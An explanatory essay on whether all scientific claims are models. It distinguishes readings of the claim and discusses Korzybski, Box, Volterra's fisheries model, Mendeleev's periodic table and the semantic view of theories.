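# Are All Scientific Claims Models, or Do Some Describe the World Directly?

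## What the claim says, and what "model" and "direct" can mean

In science, a model is an object, a structure or an imagined system that people study to learn about something else. Engineers put a small wooden car in a wind tunnel to learn how air will flow round the real one. Climate scientists run a simulated atmosphere on a computer, and economists write a few equations for a market. Models are so common in scientific work that many people have come to think every scientific claim is a model and none describes a real system directly. This report calls this the universal claim. In conversation, people usually put it more loosely, saying that science only gives us models and never the thing itself.

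The claim that all scientific statements are models can mean several different things. Some are close to truisms, but at least one, if true, would mean that no one has ever learned anything about a heart from physiology.

### Two sayings and what their authors meant

People who make the universal claim often rely on one of two sayings. "The map is not the territory" comes from Alfred Korzybski, a Polish-American engineer who founded General Semantics, a system for the disciplined use of language. In *Science and Sanity* (1933), he gave the example of Paris, Dresden and Warsaw, which lie in that order from west to east. A map that put Paris between the other two would mislead travellers, and Korzybski called such a map wrong. He wrote that a map is not the territory, but "if correct, it has a similar structure to the territory", and he thought this similarity explained why maps are useful.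 So he believed that maps can be correct, and he had a view about what makes them so.

The similarity of structure soon dropped out of the idea. *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity*, a Mapping as Process essay that transcribes Korzybski's passages, traces the omission to the popular version that S. I. Hayakawa published in 1939. Hayakawa kept the denial that a map is the territory and added that no map represents all of a territory. By 1995, the preface to a new edition of *Science and Sanity* counted as a map "everything and anything that humans formulate", including physics, chemistry and biology. This is very nearly the universal claim, and it is quite different from what Korzybski wrote about Dresden.

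The other saying, "all models are wrong", belongs to the British statistician George Box (1976), in *Science and Statistics*. Box was giving advice about how much detail to put into a model. Since no model is correct, a scientist cannot reach a correct one by piling on complications, and should look for an economical description and worry only about the errors that matter. There is no sense in fearing mice, Box remarked, "when there are tigers abroad". The better-known form, with its rider that some models are useful, heads a passage by Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*. The example there is the ideal gas law,

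PV = RT,

which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas through a constant R. No real gas obeys the law exactly. It is often a good approximation all the same, and its form is informative because it springs from a physical picture of how gas molecules behave. Box saw no need to ask whether such a model is true. If "truth" means the "whole truth", the answer has to be no.

This passage mixes two complaints, that a model is wrong and that it falls short of the whole truth. The gas law is wrong about a real gas because the pressure it yields is slightly off. "This jar holds nitrogen" is far from the whole truth about the jar, but it can still be entirely correct. Box was choosing statistical models, so he didn't need to separate the two complaints. The difference matters once someone applies the saying to all of science. A physicist's blog post at the University of Surrey,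 *All models are wrong, but some are useful*, applies it to Hooke's law for springs, Newton's law of gravity and Schrödinger's equation. It calls all three wrong, then immediately softens the word to "approximations" that work in many circumstances and fail in others.

### The vocabulary

A claim is a statement that someone puts forward as true, such as "this jar holds nitrogen". The sentence "every scientific claim is a model" is slightly odd if taken literally, because claims are true or false, while a wooden model car is neither. Its defenders must either use "model" very broadly or mean that claims depend on models in some way.

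Scientists use the word "model" very broadly, for physical objects (the wooden car, or the fruit fly that stands in for other animals), equations (those for a population of predators and prey), imagined systems (a perfectly smooth plane) and statistical summaries (a line drawn through a cloud of measurements). *Inexactitude in Science*, a post by scientists who had studied the role of models, adds verbal descriptions and even cartoons. But if any verbal description is a model, then every scientific claim put into words is a model by definition, and the universal claim is true but uninformative. Frank, Pienaar and colleagues (2026), a group of physicists and philosophers, make the same point about "representation" in *What is Physics For?* If the word means only that one thing stands in for or refers to another, then every theory outside pure mathematics represents something, which they call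 trivial. The universal claim is worth examining only when "model" has its narrower sense, a thing that people study in place of something else.

That something else is the target system, the part of the world that a model is used to learn about. For the wooden car, it is the real car. Saying that a model represents its target means, roughly, that the model stands for the target and that people can use the model to reason about the target, as a doctor learns about a patient's bones from an X-ray. What exactly makes one thing stand for another is contested, but two points are fairly safe, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) makes both. A representation need not be a copy or mirror image of its target, and a bad representation is still a representation. J. J. Thomson's early model of the atom, for example, was inaccurate but still represented atoms.

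Abstraction and idealization are two ways models differ from their targets. Abstraction means leaving features of a system out of its description without saying anything false about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* gives the example of physicists using Newton's theory of gravity to represent how the positions and velocities of the planets change. The theory leaves out the planets' colours. Idealization means deliberately describing a system as having features it lacks, such as treating ice as frictionless to work out how a puck slides, when real ice has a little friction.

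Approximation is easy to confuse with idealization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* reports a useful way of telling them apart, due to the philosopher John Norton. Suppose someone says that the pendulum on the wall takes roughly two seconds to swing there and back. This is an approximation, an inexact description of that very pendulum. Now suppose someone reasons as if the bob were a single point and the string had no mass. This brings in a second system, the ideal pendulum, which stands for the one on the wall and is distinct from it. The two procedures can work together. For small swings the ideal pendulum has a period of

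T = 2π√(L/g),

where L is the length of the string and g the acceleration due to gravity. With a string one metre long this comes to 2.01 seconds, and a physicist who has done the sum may then assert that the pendulum on the wall takes about two seconds. The route ran through an imaginary object, and the assertion at the end of it concerns a real one.

### Four things "direct" can mean

The universal claim also denies that science describes anything "directly", and this word is no clearer than "model".

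"Direct" can mean *with no intermediate object*. Engineers who measure the drag on a real car, rather than on a wooden model of it, are direct in this sense. It can also mean *with no inference*. The engineers with the real car still have to work out the drag from instrument readings, so they are not direct in this sense, whereas someone who simply sees that the car is red may be. It can mean *with no distortion*, so that nothing in the description is false of the thing described. Or it can mean *complete*, with nothing left out.

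Lewis Carroll made fun of completeness as an aim. He described mapmakers who made a map on the scale of a mile to the mile but never unrolled it, because farmers objected that it would cover the country and shut out the sun. The mapmakers used the country as its own map instead.

Weighing a bag of flour on a kitchen scale shows how the four senses of "direct" differ. The cook weighs the flour itself, not a stand-in, but infers its weight from the position of a pointer. The claim "It weighs about 500 grams" may contain no distortion, but it leaves out nearly everything else about the flour. The claim is therefore direct in two senses and indirect in the other two. Anyone who says that science never describes things directly needs to say which sense they mean.

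### Four readings of the universal claim

With these distinctions in hand, the universal claim divides into four.

| Reading | What it asserts | What it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | People reach every scientific claim by way of some model | That scientists ever do without an intermediate object |
| Incompleteness | No scientific description captures everything about its system | That any description is complete |
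| Distortion | Every scientific description says something false of its system | That any description is free of distortion |
| Substitution | Scientific claims are about models only, never about real systems | That scientific claims concern real systems at all |

The mediation, incompleteness and distortion readings each rule out directness in one of the senses above. The substitution reading goes further, because it implies that the claims are not about the real system.

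The map of the London Underground shows how the readings differ. In 1931 Harry Beck, an engineering draughtsman in the Underground's signals office, proposed a diagram that showed only lines, stations and interchanges and ignored the geography above ground. It was printed in 1933. Earlier maps followed the real layout more closely and were hard to use. The mathematician John Barrow told the magazine *Plus* that they crowded the central stations together and had to stretch a long way to include the outlying ones.

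Beck's diagram is incomplete, since it leaves out streets and tunnel depths. It also distorts distances, far more in the outer suburbs than in the centre. But it shows the order of the stations correctly. A passenger going east on the Central line from Oxford Circus reaches Tottenham Court Road and then Holborn, as the map shows. Korzybski's example of Paris, Dresden and Warsaw also concerns whether a map puts places in the right order.

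A visitor who has never been to London learns from the Underground map that Tottenham Court Road comes after Oxford Circus. Mediation holds because the visitor got the claim from a model, and incompleteness holds because the map leaves things out and is not to scale. But substitution fails, because the claim is about the railway, not the map. If the train went straight from Oxford Circus to a different station, the visitor would conclude that the map was wrong, and a claim only about the printed map could not be wrong in that way. The example settles nothing about electrons or brains, but it shows that someone can consistently accept mediation and incompleteness while rejecting substitution.

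The example also shows that people can learn true things from a model that distorts its target. A visitor can read the correct order of the stations off the diagram, even though its distances are wrong if one reads it as a scale drawing. A visitor who measured the paper with a ruler to work out how far to walk would commit what one can call the map–territory fallacy, treating a feature of a model as a feature of the system modelled.

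### Which readings follow from which

A description can be incomplete without being distorted. For example, it can leave out the colours of the planets and still be true in everything it contains. But a description that contains something false about its system is also incomplete, at least if it is consistent, because it lacks the corresponding truth.

Distortion and substitution conflict, although people often assert them together. A claim can be wrong about a gas only if it is about the gas. If scientific claims were only about models, the ideal gas law would be a perfectly correct account of ideal gases, and Box would have had no grounds for calling it wrong.

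Nor does incompleteness yield substitution. "Anna is tall" omits almost everything about Anna, and Anna is still the person it is about.

It is tempting to move from the claim that representations mediate our knowledge of the world to the claim that they replace the world as what we know. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson came close to this when he took up Korzybski's saying and wrote that representation always filters the territory out, so that the mental world is "only maps of maps, ad infinitum". Immanuel Kant, whom Frank and colleagues quote, argued more carefully for something similar. Because the object is outside us and our knowledge of it is inside us, he reasoned, we could check that knowledge against the object only by knowing the object, which would just give us more knowledge to compare with what we already have. We can therefore judge only "whether our cognition of the object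 agrees with the cognition of the object".

This is a serious point about checking claims, but it leaves open what the claims are about. The visitor on the Central line compares the map with a name on a platform wall. Seeing the name may be one more representation, but it and the map both represent the same station. Getting from "we only ever reach it through models" to "we only ever talk about models" requires a further premise, such as that people can make claims only about what they can access without an intermediary. Frank and colleagues do offer a further premise, that in quantum physics nobody can separate a system's properties from the experiment that probes them. But their conclusion is not quite substitution, because they hold that science concerns the interaction between investigators and what they investigate, which is more than a model.

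The choice of reading matters to the older dispute between scientific realism and instrumentalism. Realists hold that science aims at truth about the world, including what no one can observe, and that its best theories largely reach it. Instrumentalists hold that theories are tools for prediction and control, and that nobody needs to believe them as descriptions of unobservable things. A realist can accept that every description is incomplete and that scientists reach every claim through some model, and remain a realist. On those readings, the claim that all scientific claims are models does not establish instrumentalism, although people sometimes offer it as a quick argument for that view.

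## Studying a system through a stand-in, and describing it without one

The mediation reading, on which people reach every scientific claim through some model, is partly a claim about how scientists work. Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *The strategy of model-based science* (2006), and Michael Weisberg, in *Who is a Modeler?* (2004, published 2007), deny that all scientists work this way. They distinguish two ways of theorizing. A modeller sets up a simpler, hypothetical system, works out how it behaves, and then asks how far the real system resembles it. Other theorists pick out some features of the phenomenon itself, ignore the rest, and look for order in what remains. Weisberg calls this abstract direct representation, abstract because it leaves things out and direct because no intermediate object comes between the theorist and the phenomenon. If good science sometimes proceeds like this, the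 mediation reading is false as a description of scientific practice.

### Volterra's fish

Weisberg's example of a modeller is the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra. His son-in-law, the zoologist Umberto D'Ancona, had compiled statistics from the fish markets of Trieste, Fiume (now Rijeka) and Venice for 1905 to 1923. These markets took almost all the fish caught in the northern Adriatic, according to GBIF's *Historical landings from the Rijeka (Croatia) fish market between 1914 and 1932*. D'Ancona looked at the percentage of the catch made up of selachians, the group that includes sharks and rays. *The Paradox of Vito Volterra’s Predator-Prey Model* (Ginoux, 2018) reports that this percentage rose in 1915–1920, when the war had reduced fishing. Squid, Norwegian lobster and several kinds of cod became scarcer. This was puzzling, since less fishing ought to help all of them. D'Ancona suspected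 that fishing normally kept predator numbers down and so favoured their prey, and he asked Volterra whether mathematics could explain the changes.

Volterra (1928), in *Variations and Fluctuations of the Number of Individuals in Animal Species*, started from hypotheses that he admitted were "rough and simple". He let the number of fish be any positive number, fractions included. He assumed that births and deaths happen all the time, in proportion to the size of the population, and he ignored differences of age and size. Without predators the prey would multiply without limit, and without prey the predators would die out. The two species meet at a rate proportional to the product of their numbers. With x for the number of prey and y for the number of predators, this gives

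dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = cxy − dy.

Here a is the rate at which prey multiply on their own, and d is the rate at which predators die off without food. The constants b and c measure how much the encounters cost the prey and benefit the predators. Both populations hold steady when the right-hand sides are zero, which happens when

x = d/c and y = a/b.

The populations are usually not at this point, and Volterra proved that they then circle it indefinitely. Prey multiply, predators multiply by eating them, the prey run short, the predators starve, and the cycle begins again. The steady values still matter because they are also the averages over a cycle. Dividing the first equation by x shows that the logarithm of x changes at the rate a − by. Over a full cycle x returns to where it started, so these changes add up to zero, and the average of y must be a/b. The same argument applied to the second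 equation shows that the average of x is d/c.

Now suppose that boats remove both kinds of fish at a rate e, in proportion to their numbers. The growth rate of the prey drops from a to a − e, and the death rate of the predators rises from d to d + e. As long as e is smaller than a, the averages become

prey: (d + e)/c

predators: (a − e)/b.

Fishing therefore raises the average number of prey and lowers the average number of predators. When a war keeps boats in port, e falls and both effects reverse. With the invented values a = 1, b = 0.01, c = 0.001 and d = 0.5, an unfished sea averages 500 prey and 100 predators, so predators are a sixth of the fish. With fishing at e = 0.2, it averages 700 prey and 80 predators, so predators are about a tenth. The rise in prey is surprising but simple to explain. The predator population holds steady when predators eat enough to replace their dead, and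 because boats add to the dead, this takes more prey.

The statistician Egon Pearson objected in 1927 that D'Ancona had not allowed for changes in fishing techniques. This is a serious worry, because markets record only what boats land, and new gear could change the share of sharks in the catch even if their share in the sea stayed the same. The mathematical result has held up better than its first application. Weisberg describes later work that derived the same effect from models in which crowding slows the growth of the prey, and from others in which predators have limited appetites. Because of this effect, a pesticide that kills both aphids and the wasps that eat them can leave a farmer with more aphids.

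On Weisberg's account, Volterra's equations directly describe two imaginary populations, and describe the real populations in the Adriatic only indirectly, through whatever resemblance the imaginary ones bear to them. Weisberg compares the equations to a blueprint for a scale model of an aeroplane. The blueprint shows the model, which stands for the aeroplane.

### Mendeleev's elements

Weisberg's contrasting case is the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev, who could find no good textbook for teaching inorganic chemistry and wanted a classification that would show what the elements had in common. He could have based it on colour, density, melting point or many other properties. He chose atomic weight, valency (the ratio in which an element combines with others, so that one carbon atom combines with four hydrogen atoms) and isomorphism, which then meant that salts of similar metals form crystals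 of similar shape.

Mendeleev first put the elements in a single line by weight, then looked for places to break the line so that elements with similar chemistry would fall into the same group. He wrote names and properties on cards and played what Weisberg calls "chemical solitaire" on long train journeys. When an element's weight and chemistry pointed to different groups, he sometimes went by chemistry. By weight alone beryllium belonged in nitrogen's group, but it behaves like magnesium, so he put it with magnesium. He announced the arrangement in February 1869.

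The arrangement had gaps, and Mendeleev took them for undiscovered elements. He worked out their properties from the trends around each gap and named them with the prefix "eka", Sanskrit for "one". Weisberg sets his predictions beside what chemists later measured:

| Predicted in 1871 | Found as | Atomic weight, predicted and found | Specific gravity, predicted and found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eka-aluminium | Gallium (1875) | 68; 69.9 | 6.0; 5.96 |
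| Eka-boron | Scandium (1879) | 44; 43.79 | 3.5; 3.86 |
| Eka-silicon | Germanium (1886) | 72; 72.3 | 5.5; 5.47 |

Weisberg counts Mendeleev's work as direct because Mendeleev never set up a second system to stand in for the elements. He ignored most of what chemists knew about the elements, but the trends he found were in the elements themselves. When he predicted a metal with an atomic weight of about 68, he meant a real metal that chemists might find, and one of them discovered it in 1875.

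Godfrey-Smith's examples show that both strategies can be used to study the same subject. In 1987 the biologist Leo Buss wrote a book on how new units of life evolve, such as many-celled organisms from single cells. He studied how cell reproduction relates to the reproduction of whole organisms in known species. In 1995 John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry addressed some of the same questions by describing idealized mechanisms that could cause such transitions. Their explanations, if they work, would also apply to organisms that have never existed.

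### Where the contrast blurs

Knuuttila and Loettgers (2016), in *Modelling as Indirect Representation?*, went back to Volterra's own writings and found a less clear-cut example of studying a system through a stand-in. In Weisberg's account, Volterra imagined his two populations before looking at fish or statistics, and compared them with the sea last. But Volterra set out to explain D'Ancona's statistics, so those findings shaped the model from the start. He said he wanted to isolate the causes at work in real fisheries, and he separated external causes, such as the seasons, from internal ones, the fertility and appetite of the species. The interactions among species in the sea proved too complicated to separate in this way, so he turned to what he called the method of hypothesis. He assumed that internal causes alone could make the numbers rise and fall, and checked mathematically whether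 this was so.

Volterra took his tools from physics, basing the rule for encounters on the rule for collisions between the particles of two gases. He also wanted every basic quantity in the theory to be measurable, whereas D'Ancona was content to treat the models as working hypotheses.

The American mathematician Alfred Lotka had published the same pair of equations in 1920, and he fits the picture of a modeller better. He began with a very general equation, inspired by chemistry, for how the amounts of a system's components change together. He applied a special case of it to a biological system in one paper and to a chemical system in another, then turned to parasites and their hosts in 1925. Knuuttila and Loettgers conclude that much of the apparent indirectness of modelling comes from carrying mathematical tools from one field to another, as Lotka did.

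Volterra's footnotes give some support to each side. He wrote that D'Ancona's request spurred him to formulate the problem, which fits Knuuttila and Loettgers's account. He also wrote that the two men worked independently and were pleased to find that calculation and observation agreed, which is close to the order of events in Weisberg's account. So Volterra probably had the Adriatic in mind throughout, but he derived his law for a simplified population in which fish do not differ by age and their number need not be whole.

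In *Is Scientific Modeling an Indirect Methodology?*, the computer scientist Karlis Podnieks (2009) attacks the other half of the contrast, the idea that some theorists describe the world directly. Mendeleev worked from books and papers, not from samples of all 63 known elements, and those writings drew on a long history of chemical theory, some of it hypothetical. Chemists later had to refine even the notion of atomic weight when they discovered that atoms of the same element can differ in mass. Podnieks concludes that "direct" theorists are modellers who don't notice that they are modelling, because they take the theory they work in to be the final truth.

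This conflates relying on a theory with studying a stand-in. A doctor who reads a patient's file relies on other people's records and theories, but still draws conclusions about the patient. Mendeleev's table involved inference, so it was not direct in every sense, but even a mistaken belief about the weight of gallium is a belief about gallium. Podnieks does not end up defending the universal claim either. He argues that if every future theory in physics keeps quarks, physicists need nothing more to regard their account of quarks as a direct representation. He thinks direct theorizing comes late, when a line of models has succeeded.

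The periodic table may also idealize slightly, since chemists assign properties to pure elements and real samples contain impurities. *Model-Based Theorising in Cognitive Neuroscience*, a paper that compares the two strategies, finds abstraction and idealization in both. Weisberg and Godfrey-Smith can accept this, since their contrast depends on whether the theorist studies a second system. A slightly idealized table would support the distortion reading of the universal claim but not the mediation reading. Knuuttila and Loettgers mention a different objection from Eric Scerri, a historian of the periodic table, who denies that the table is an example of theorizing at all. Even if he is right, Mendeleev used the table to make claims about elements that nobody had yet seen, and the universal claim has to cover those claims too.

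A more damaging point, also from the paper on cognitive neuroscience, is that researchers could have found Volterra's result without a model, by experimenting on predators and prey. The contrast is therefore between what theorists do and intend, and either activity can produce the same claim. "Lighter fishing favours sharks" means the same whether someone derived it from equations or found it by counting sharks. This makes the contrast a poor basis for dividing scientific claims into two kinds. It also counts against the universal claim, because a claim that people can reach without a model does not depend on one. D'Ancona, for example, used market statistics rather than a model population to find that selachians made up more of the catch during the war. Defenders of the mediation reading would have to argue that those statistics are themselves models.

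### Imagining things about the real fish

Weisberg considers the objection to his account that, if Volterra's equations fit the Adriatic fairly well, we could call them an approximate description of the Adriatic and forget the imaginary populations. He replies that theorists analyse a model before they know how similar it is to the real system, so they cannot yet be giving an approximate description of that system. He grants that they may be able to treat the equations that way once they know. This reply is not very strong, because a rumour about Anna is about Anna before anyone has checked it, and Volterra's equations might likewise have been about the Adriatic before he knew how well they fitted.

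The philosophers Arnon Levy and Adam Toon go further and hold that modellers describe the real system from the start. They draw on the philosopher of art Kendall Walton's account of fiction as a game of make-believe. Children in a wood may agree that tree stumps are bears. The stumps are then props, and the rules of the game determine what the players should imagine, so a stump hidden in a thicket counts as a hidden bear. The game doesn't require any bears to exist, even imaginary ones. Knuuttila (2020), in *Models, Fictions and Artifacts*, quotes Levy's description of models as "imaginative descriptions of real-world phenomena" and Toon's statement that they "prescribe us to imagine things about the actual system". On this view, Volterra's readers are meant to imagine that the real fish in the Adriatic, not fictional ones, have no ages and meet like particles in a gas.

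This view removes the puzzle of how anyone compares a shark with an imaginary predator, which does not exist and so has no actual properties to compare. Levy objects that nobody can observe or come into contact with such things. The view also explains how a description can be mistaken. Pearson could dispute Volterra's account because it was about the Adriatic itself. And it allows an idealized description to be partly true, as Levy thinks it can be. Volterra's might be false about the ages of fish but true about the effect of fishing.

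The view has more trouble with models that have no target. Weisberg mentions that the biologist R. A. Fisher recommended working out how a species with three sexes would reproduce, to understand why real species have two. There is no three-sexed species to imagine things about. Levy and Toon could treat such models as pure fiction, but then they need one account for Fisher's species and another for Volterra's fish, although theorists study both in much the same way. General models raise a related difficulty, because the very simple models of sexual and asexual reproduction that biologists use to study the evolution of sex don't describe any particular organism.

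Knuuttila thinks the biggest problem with the direct view is that it cannot explain how people use one thing to reason about another, which many philosophers regard as central to modelling. Scientists do seem to study stand-ins. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Models and Fictions in Science*, observes that they spend much of their time considering things they know are not part of the world, such as infinitely large populations.

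Weisberg and defenders of the direct view disagree about Volterra, but both positions count against the universal claim. If Weisberg is right, Volterra used a stand-in and Mendeleev did not. If Levy and Toon are right, even Volterra described real fish, though falsely in some respects. Fisher's three-sexed species gives some support to the substitution reading, on which scientific claims are only about models, because a claim about how that species would reproduce is about a model. But Fisher studied it to understand species with two sexes, and his conclusions about those are about real animals.

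### Models as things people build

Knuuttila proposes looking at what scientists make rather than for what a model describes. On this artefactual view, a model is an object that people construct to answer a scientific question. The equations on the page are part of the model, whereas Weisberg treats them as a description of it. One of Knuuttila's reasons is that scientists can share and manipulate equations, programs and physical devices, but cannot inspect each other's imaginings. Another is that many models are too complicated for anyone to imagine.

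The material matters as well. Biologists can model Volterra's predators and prey with two equations for whole populations, or with a computer program that follows each animal. The equations are easier to handle, but only the program lets them study encounters between neighbours. In another of her examples, engineers built a 1.5-acre model of San Francisco Bay, with flowing water to imitate the tides. It showed that a plan to dam the bay would be disastrous, and the plan was dropped.

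Knuuttila denies that models give knowledge simply by representing their targets accurately. On her view, part of a model's justification comes from the theory, data and mathematics used to build it, and the rest from checking its results against other models and experiments. Her reading of Volterra fits this view a little too neatly. She writes that he was not even remotely interested in depicting any particular predators and prey realistically, which is hard to reconcile with the insistence on testing that she and Loettgers had documented. The artefactual view also gives little support to the substitution reading. People built the bay model to answer a question about a real bay, and they acted on the answer.

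Sartori (2026), in *Representation and Artefactualism*, tries to reconcile the artefactual view with the idea that models represent. He defines a model as an object that people interpret so that it makes certain properties stand out. A model need not have a target. An architect's model of an unbuilt bridge has none yet, and a toy model that physicists use only to prepare for a better one has none either. People can also use a model to represent a real system, by taking it to stand for that system, translating its features where necessary and ascribing the results to the system.

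Sartori also connects some apparently targetless models to the world. The economist James Tobin built a Keynesian model that produced the same cycles in money and inflation as Milton Friedman's models, which rested on a rival theory. Knuuttila takes Tobin's model to show only what is possible. Sartori replies that it can still support the claim that real economies could work this way under certain conditions.

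The reconciliation has limits. Sartori concedes that representation alone cannot explain why conclusions from a model turn out right, and that the evidence for them has to come partly from outside the model. He also counts measuring devices as representational models, including litmus paper and the water fleas that biologists use to detect toxins. Using "model" this broadly brings the mediation reading closer to being true of measurement, but also makes it less surprising. It does not support the substitution reading, though. For Sartori, a model represents its target accurately only if the target has the properties that people ascribe to it, and whether it has them does not depend on anyone's intentions. Someone may declare that a pencil is a model of the universe, but it will be a bad model unless the universe is like the pencil in some respect.

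## Theories as collections of models, and how a model becomes a claim

A defender of the universal claim could grant that Mendeleev worked without a stand-in and still argue that the theories scientists end up with consist of models. Many philosophers of science hold that a scientific theory is a collection of models. If they are right, a short argument seems to deliver the universal claim:

1. Scientific theories are collections of models.
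2. Scientific claims belong to scientific theories.
3. So scientific claims are models.

The first premise is the semantic view of theories. Suppe (1989), in *The Semantic Conception of Theories and Scientific Realism*, thought it was probably the most widely held account of theories among philosophers of science. But Suppe and the others who developed the view did not draw the conclusion, because they thought scientists put forward more than the models.

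### Axioms and correspondence rules

The semantic view replaced an older one, on which a theory consists of sentences. The logical empiricists, philosophers who wanted to make the logic of science exact, developed the older view between the 1920s and the 1960s. Lutz (2015), in *What Was the Syntax-Semantics Debate in the Philosophy of Science About?*, describes Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel's version, which Hilary Putnam later called the received view. On this version, a theory has axioms written in formal logic, which contain theoretical terms such as "temperature" or "electron". Other terms refer to things that people can observe. Correspondence rules are sentences that use both kinds of terms to tie the axioms to observation. One such rule might be that when a mercury thermometer in a liquid settles at the mark 20, the liquid has a temperature of 20 degrees. Sentences can be true or false,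 so the argument above could not start from the received view.

Suppe thought that the received view treated one theory as several. If correspondence rules are part of a theory, then anyone who finds a new way to measure temperature changes the rules and so replaces the theory. But scientists don't think that physicists acquired a new theory of heat when they started using electrical thermometers. Suppe also objected that if a theory is made of sentences, rewording its axioms produces a different theory. But physicists regard wave mechanics and matrix mechanics, which look very different on paper, as two formulations of one quantum theory.

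The objection about rewording is weaker than it looks. As Lutz points out, the received view already treated logically equivalent sets of axioms as one theory, and its defenders could also have treated two sets as one theory whenever suitable definitions turn each into the other. Lutz also rejects the common charge that Carnap and Hempel restricted theories to first-order logic, which is too weak for much of mathematics, since both used stronger systems. The critics may not have read their opponents closely. By his own account, Suppe dismissed the logical empiricists in eight pages of a 396-page dissertation and came to appreciate their work only later.

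The objection about measurement is better, but Ruyant (2026), in *What's Wrong with the Semantic Conception of Scientific Theories*, doubts that it favours models over sentences. A defender of the received view could leave the correspondence rules out of the theory. The axioms would then have no connection with anything observable, but a collection of mathematical structures has none on its own either.

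### Structures and isomorphism

In 1960 the philosopher Patrick Suppes proposed that philosophers of science adopt the logicians' notion of a model. In logic, a model of a set of sentences is a structure in which they are all true. Bas van Fraassen wrote, figuratively, that "the theory would be true if this model was the whole world". The semantic view holds that a theory is the collection of structures that satisfy its equations, and that the equations are only one way to specify that collection.

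Suppe and van Fraassen often describe these structures as paths through a space of possible states. In Newton's mechanics, three numbers give a particle's position and three give its momentum, so a system of n particles needs 6n numbers, or twelve for the sun and one planet. Each possible state of the sun and planet is a point in a twelve-dimensional space, and the laws determine which paths through the space the system can take. Volterra's theory needs only two numbers, one for prey and one for predators, and its paths are closed loops. Suppe had started thinking this way as an undergraduate, when he spent summers at General Electric and looked into simulating jet engines on a computer.

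A structure is a set of objects together with relations on them. Logicians treat a relation between two objects simply as a set of ordered pairs. Korzybski's three cities form a structure whose objects are

{Paris, Dresden, Warsaw}

and whose only relation, "lies west of", is

{(Paris, Dresden), (Paris, Warsaw), (Dresden, Warsaw)}.

The numbers 1, 2 and 3 form another structure, with the relation "is less than":

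{(1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3)}.

Two structures are isomorphic when their objects can be matched one to one, with none left over, so that a relation holds between objects in the first structure exactly when the corresponding relation holds between their partners in the second. Here the matching is Paris with 1, Dresden with 2 and Warsaw with 3. Of the six ways to match the three cities with the three numbers, only this one works. Matching Paris with 2 and Dresden with 1, for example, fails because Paris is west of Dresden but 2 is not less than 1.

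Having the same number of objects and pairs is not enough. Rock, paper, scissors also has three objects and three pairs, since paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors. But Paris lies west of both other cities, and nothing in the game beats both other objects, so no matching of the cities to the objects preserves the relations.

Isomorphism ignores what the objects are, and this matters for the universal claim. Korzybski's example of a wrong map put Paris between Dresden and Warsaw. The map is three dots in a row, and any three dots in a row are isomorphic to the three cities in their real order. The map is wrong because its labels match the left-hand dot with Dresden and the middle one with Paris, which does not preserve that order. Without labels, the dots would be neither right nor wrong about Europe. Ruyant argues more generally that people must settle what the parts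 of a structure refer to before they can assess whether it resembles anything.

### From a model to a claim

The problem with the argument from the semantic view starts with the word "model". Thomson-Jones (2012), in *Models and the Semantic View*, distinguishes two main uses. In the logicians' sense, a model of some sentences is something that makes them true. In the other sense, a model represents something, as when engineers use a wooden car to represent a real one. Thomson-Jones notes that a real electrical circuit can be a model in the first sense. If every resistor in the circuit heats up when a current passes through it, the circuit is a model of the sentence "Every resistor heats up when a current passes through it." So if "model" keeps its logical sense throughout the argument, the conclusion does not separate science from real systems, because real systems can be models too.

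If "model" instead means a representation, the second premise, that scientific claims belong to theories, is ambiguous. It may mean that the claims are members of a theory's collection of models, which is false because the members are structures, and structures, unlike sentences, cannot be true or false. Or it may mean that scientists use the collection to make claims, which is true but does not turn the claims into models. *What Scientific Theories Could Not Be (Halvorson)* (2012), a post on the blog M-Phi, says that anyone who treats a theory as something that cannot be true assumes instrumentalism from the start, and calls this cheating.

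Philosophers who hold the semantic view fill this gap with a second component. According to Suppe, someone who puts forward a theory specifies a structure and also asserts that real phenomena stand in a certain relation to it. The name for this assertion, "theoretical hypothesis", comes from the American philosopher Ronald Giere. Giere (2004), in *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality*, explains the division of labour with a weight on a spring. The model is a simple harmonic oscillator, which by definition has a force pulling it back towards its resting point in proportion to its displacement x:

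F = −kx.

Here k measures the stiffness of the spring. It follows from Newton's second law that an oscillator of mass m has a period of

T = 2π√(m/k).

With a mass of half a kilogram and a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre, the period is 0.99 seconds. Even if we add that x is the displacement of a weight on a spring, we have described only an abstract weight on an abstract spring and made no claim about the world. We make one when we pick out a particular spring in the laboratory and claim that its period is, for example, within two per cent of the calculated one. If we then measure 1.2 seconds with a stopwatch, this hypothesis is false, but the definition of the abstract oscillator is unaffected and its period is still 0.99 seconds.

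Giere's account partly supports the substitution reading. He holds that Newton's laws of motion, taken as universal statements about the world, are either empty or false, and that if they describe anything, they describe a highly abstract object. On his view, the laws work as templates for building models. He says the same of the principles of evolutionary theory. He acknowledges that almost everyone regards that theory as empirical, but answers that biologists have successfully applied models built on its principles to real populations. So on his view some of the most famous statements in science are not about real systems, but a great many less famous ones are. For example, James Watson's model of DNA was made of tin and cardboard, but the conclusion that DNA has the form of a double helix was about DNA itself, and Giere does not see how any adequate account of science could question the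 legitimacy of that conclusion.

Van Fraassen has a weaker counterpart to the theoretical hypothesis. In his 1980 book, according to Lutz, he calls a theory empirically adequate when everything that appears in observation and measurement is isomorphic to a suitable part of one of its models. On his view, called constructive empiricism, accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate. His earlier work also used "elementary statements", which say that a quantity has a certain value at a certain time, such as "This bag has a mass of 500 grams at noon." Van Fraassen and Giere disagree about how much a scientist should believe, but both supplement the models with claims that can be true or false of real things.

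### How much language a theory needs

The semantic view was supposed to free theories from language, but theoretical hypotheses reintroduce it. In 2001 Anjan Chakravartty argued that scientific realists, who believe that good theories correspond to the world, cannot avoid this. A structure corresponds to nothing in particular until someone specifies which of its parts stand for which things, and Chakravartty held that this takes statements that people can interpret as being about the world. So the semantic view's supposed advantage, its independence from language, is no use to a realist. In *Realism about Structure* (2006), French and Saatsi think that a proper understanding of the role of language can answer this worry. They find it harder to say what makes a theory approximately true while keeping the emphasis on structure.

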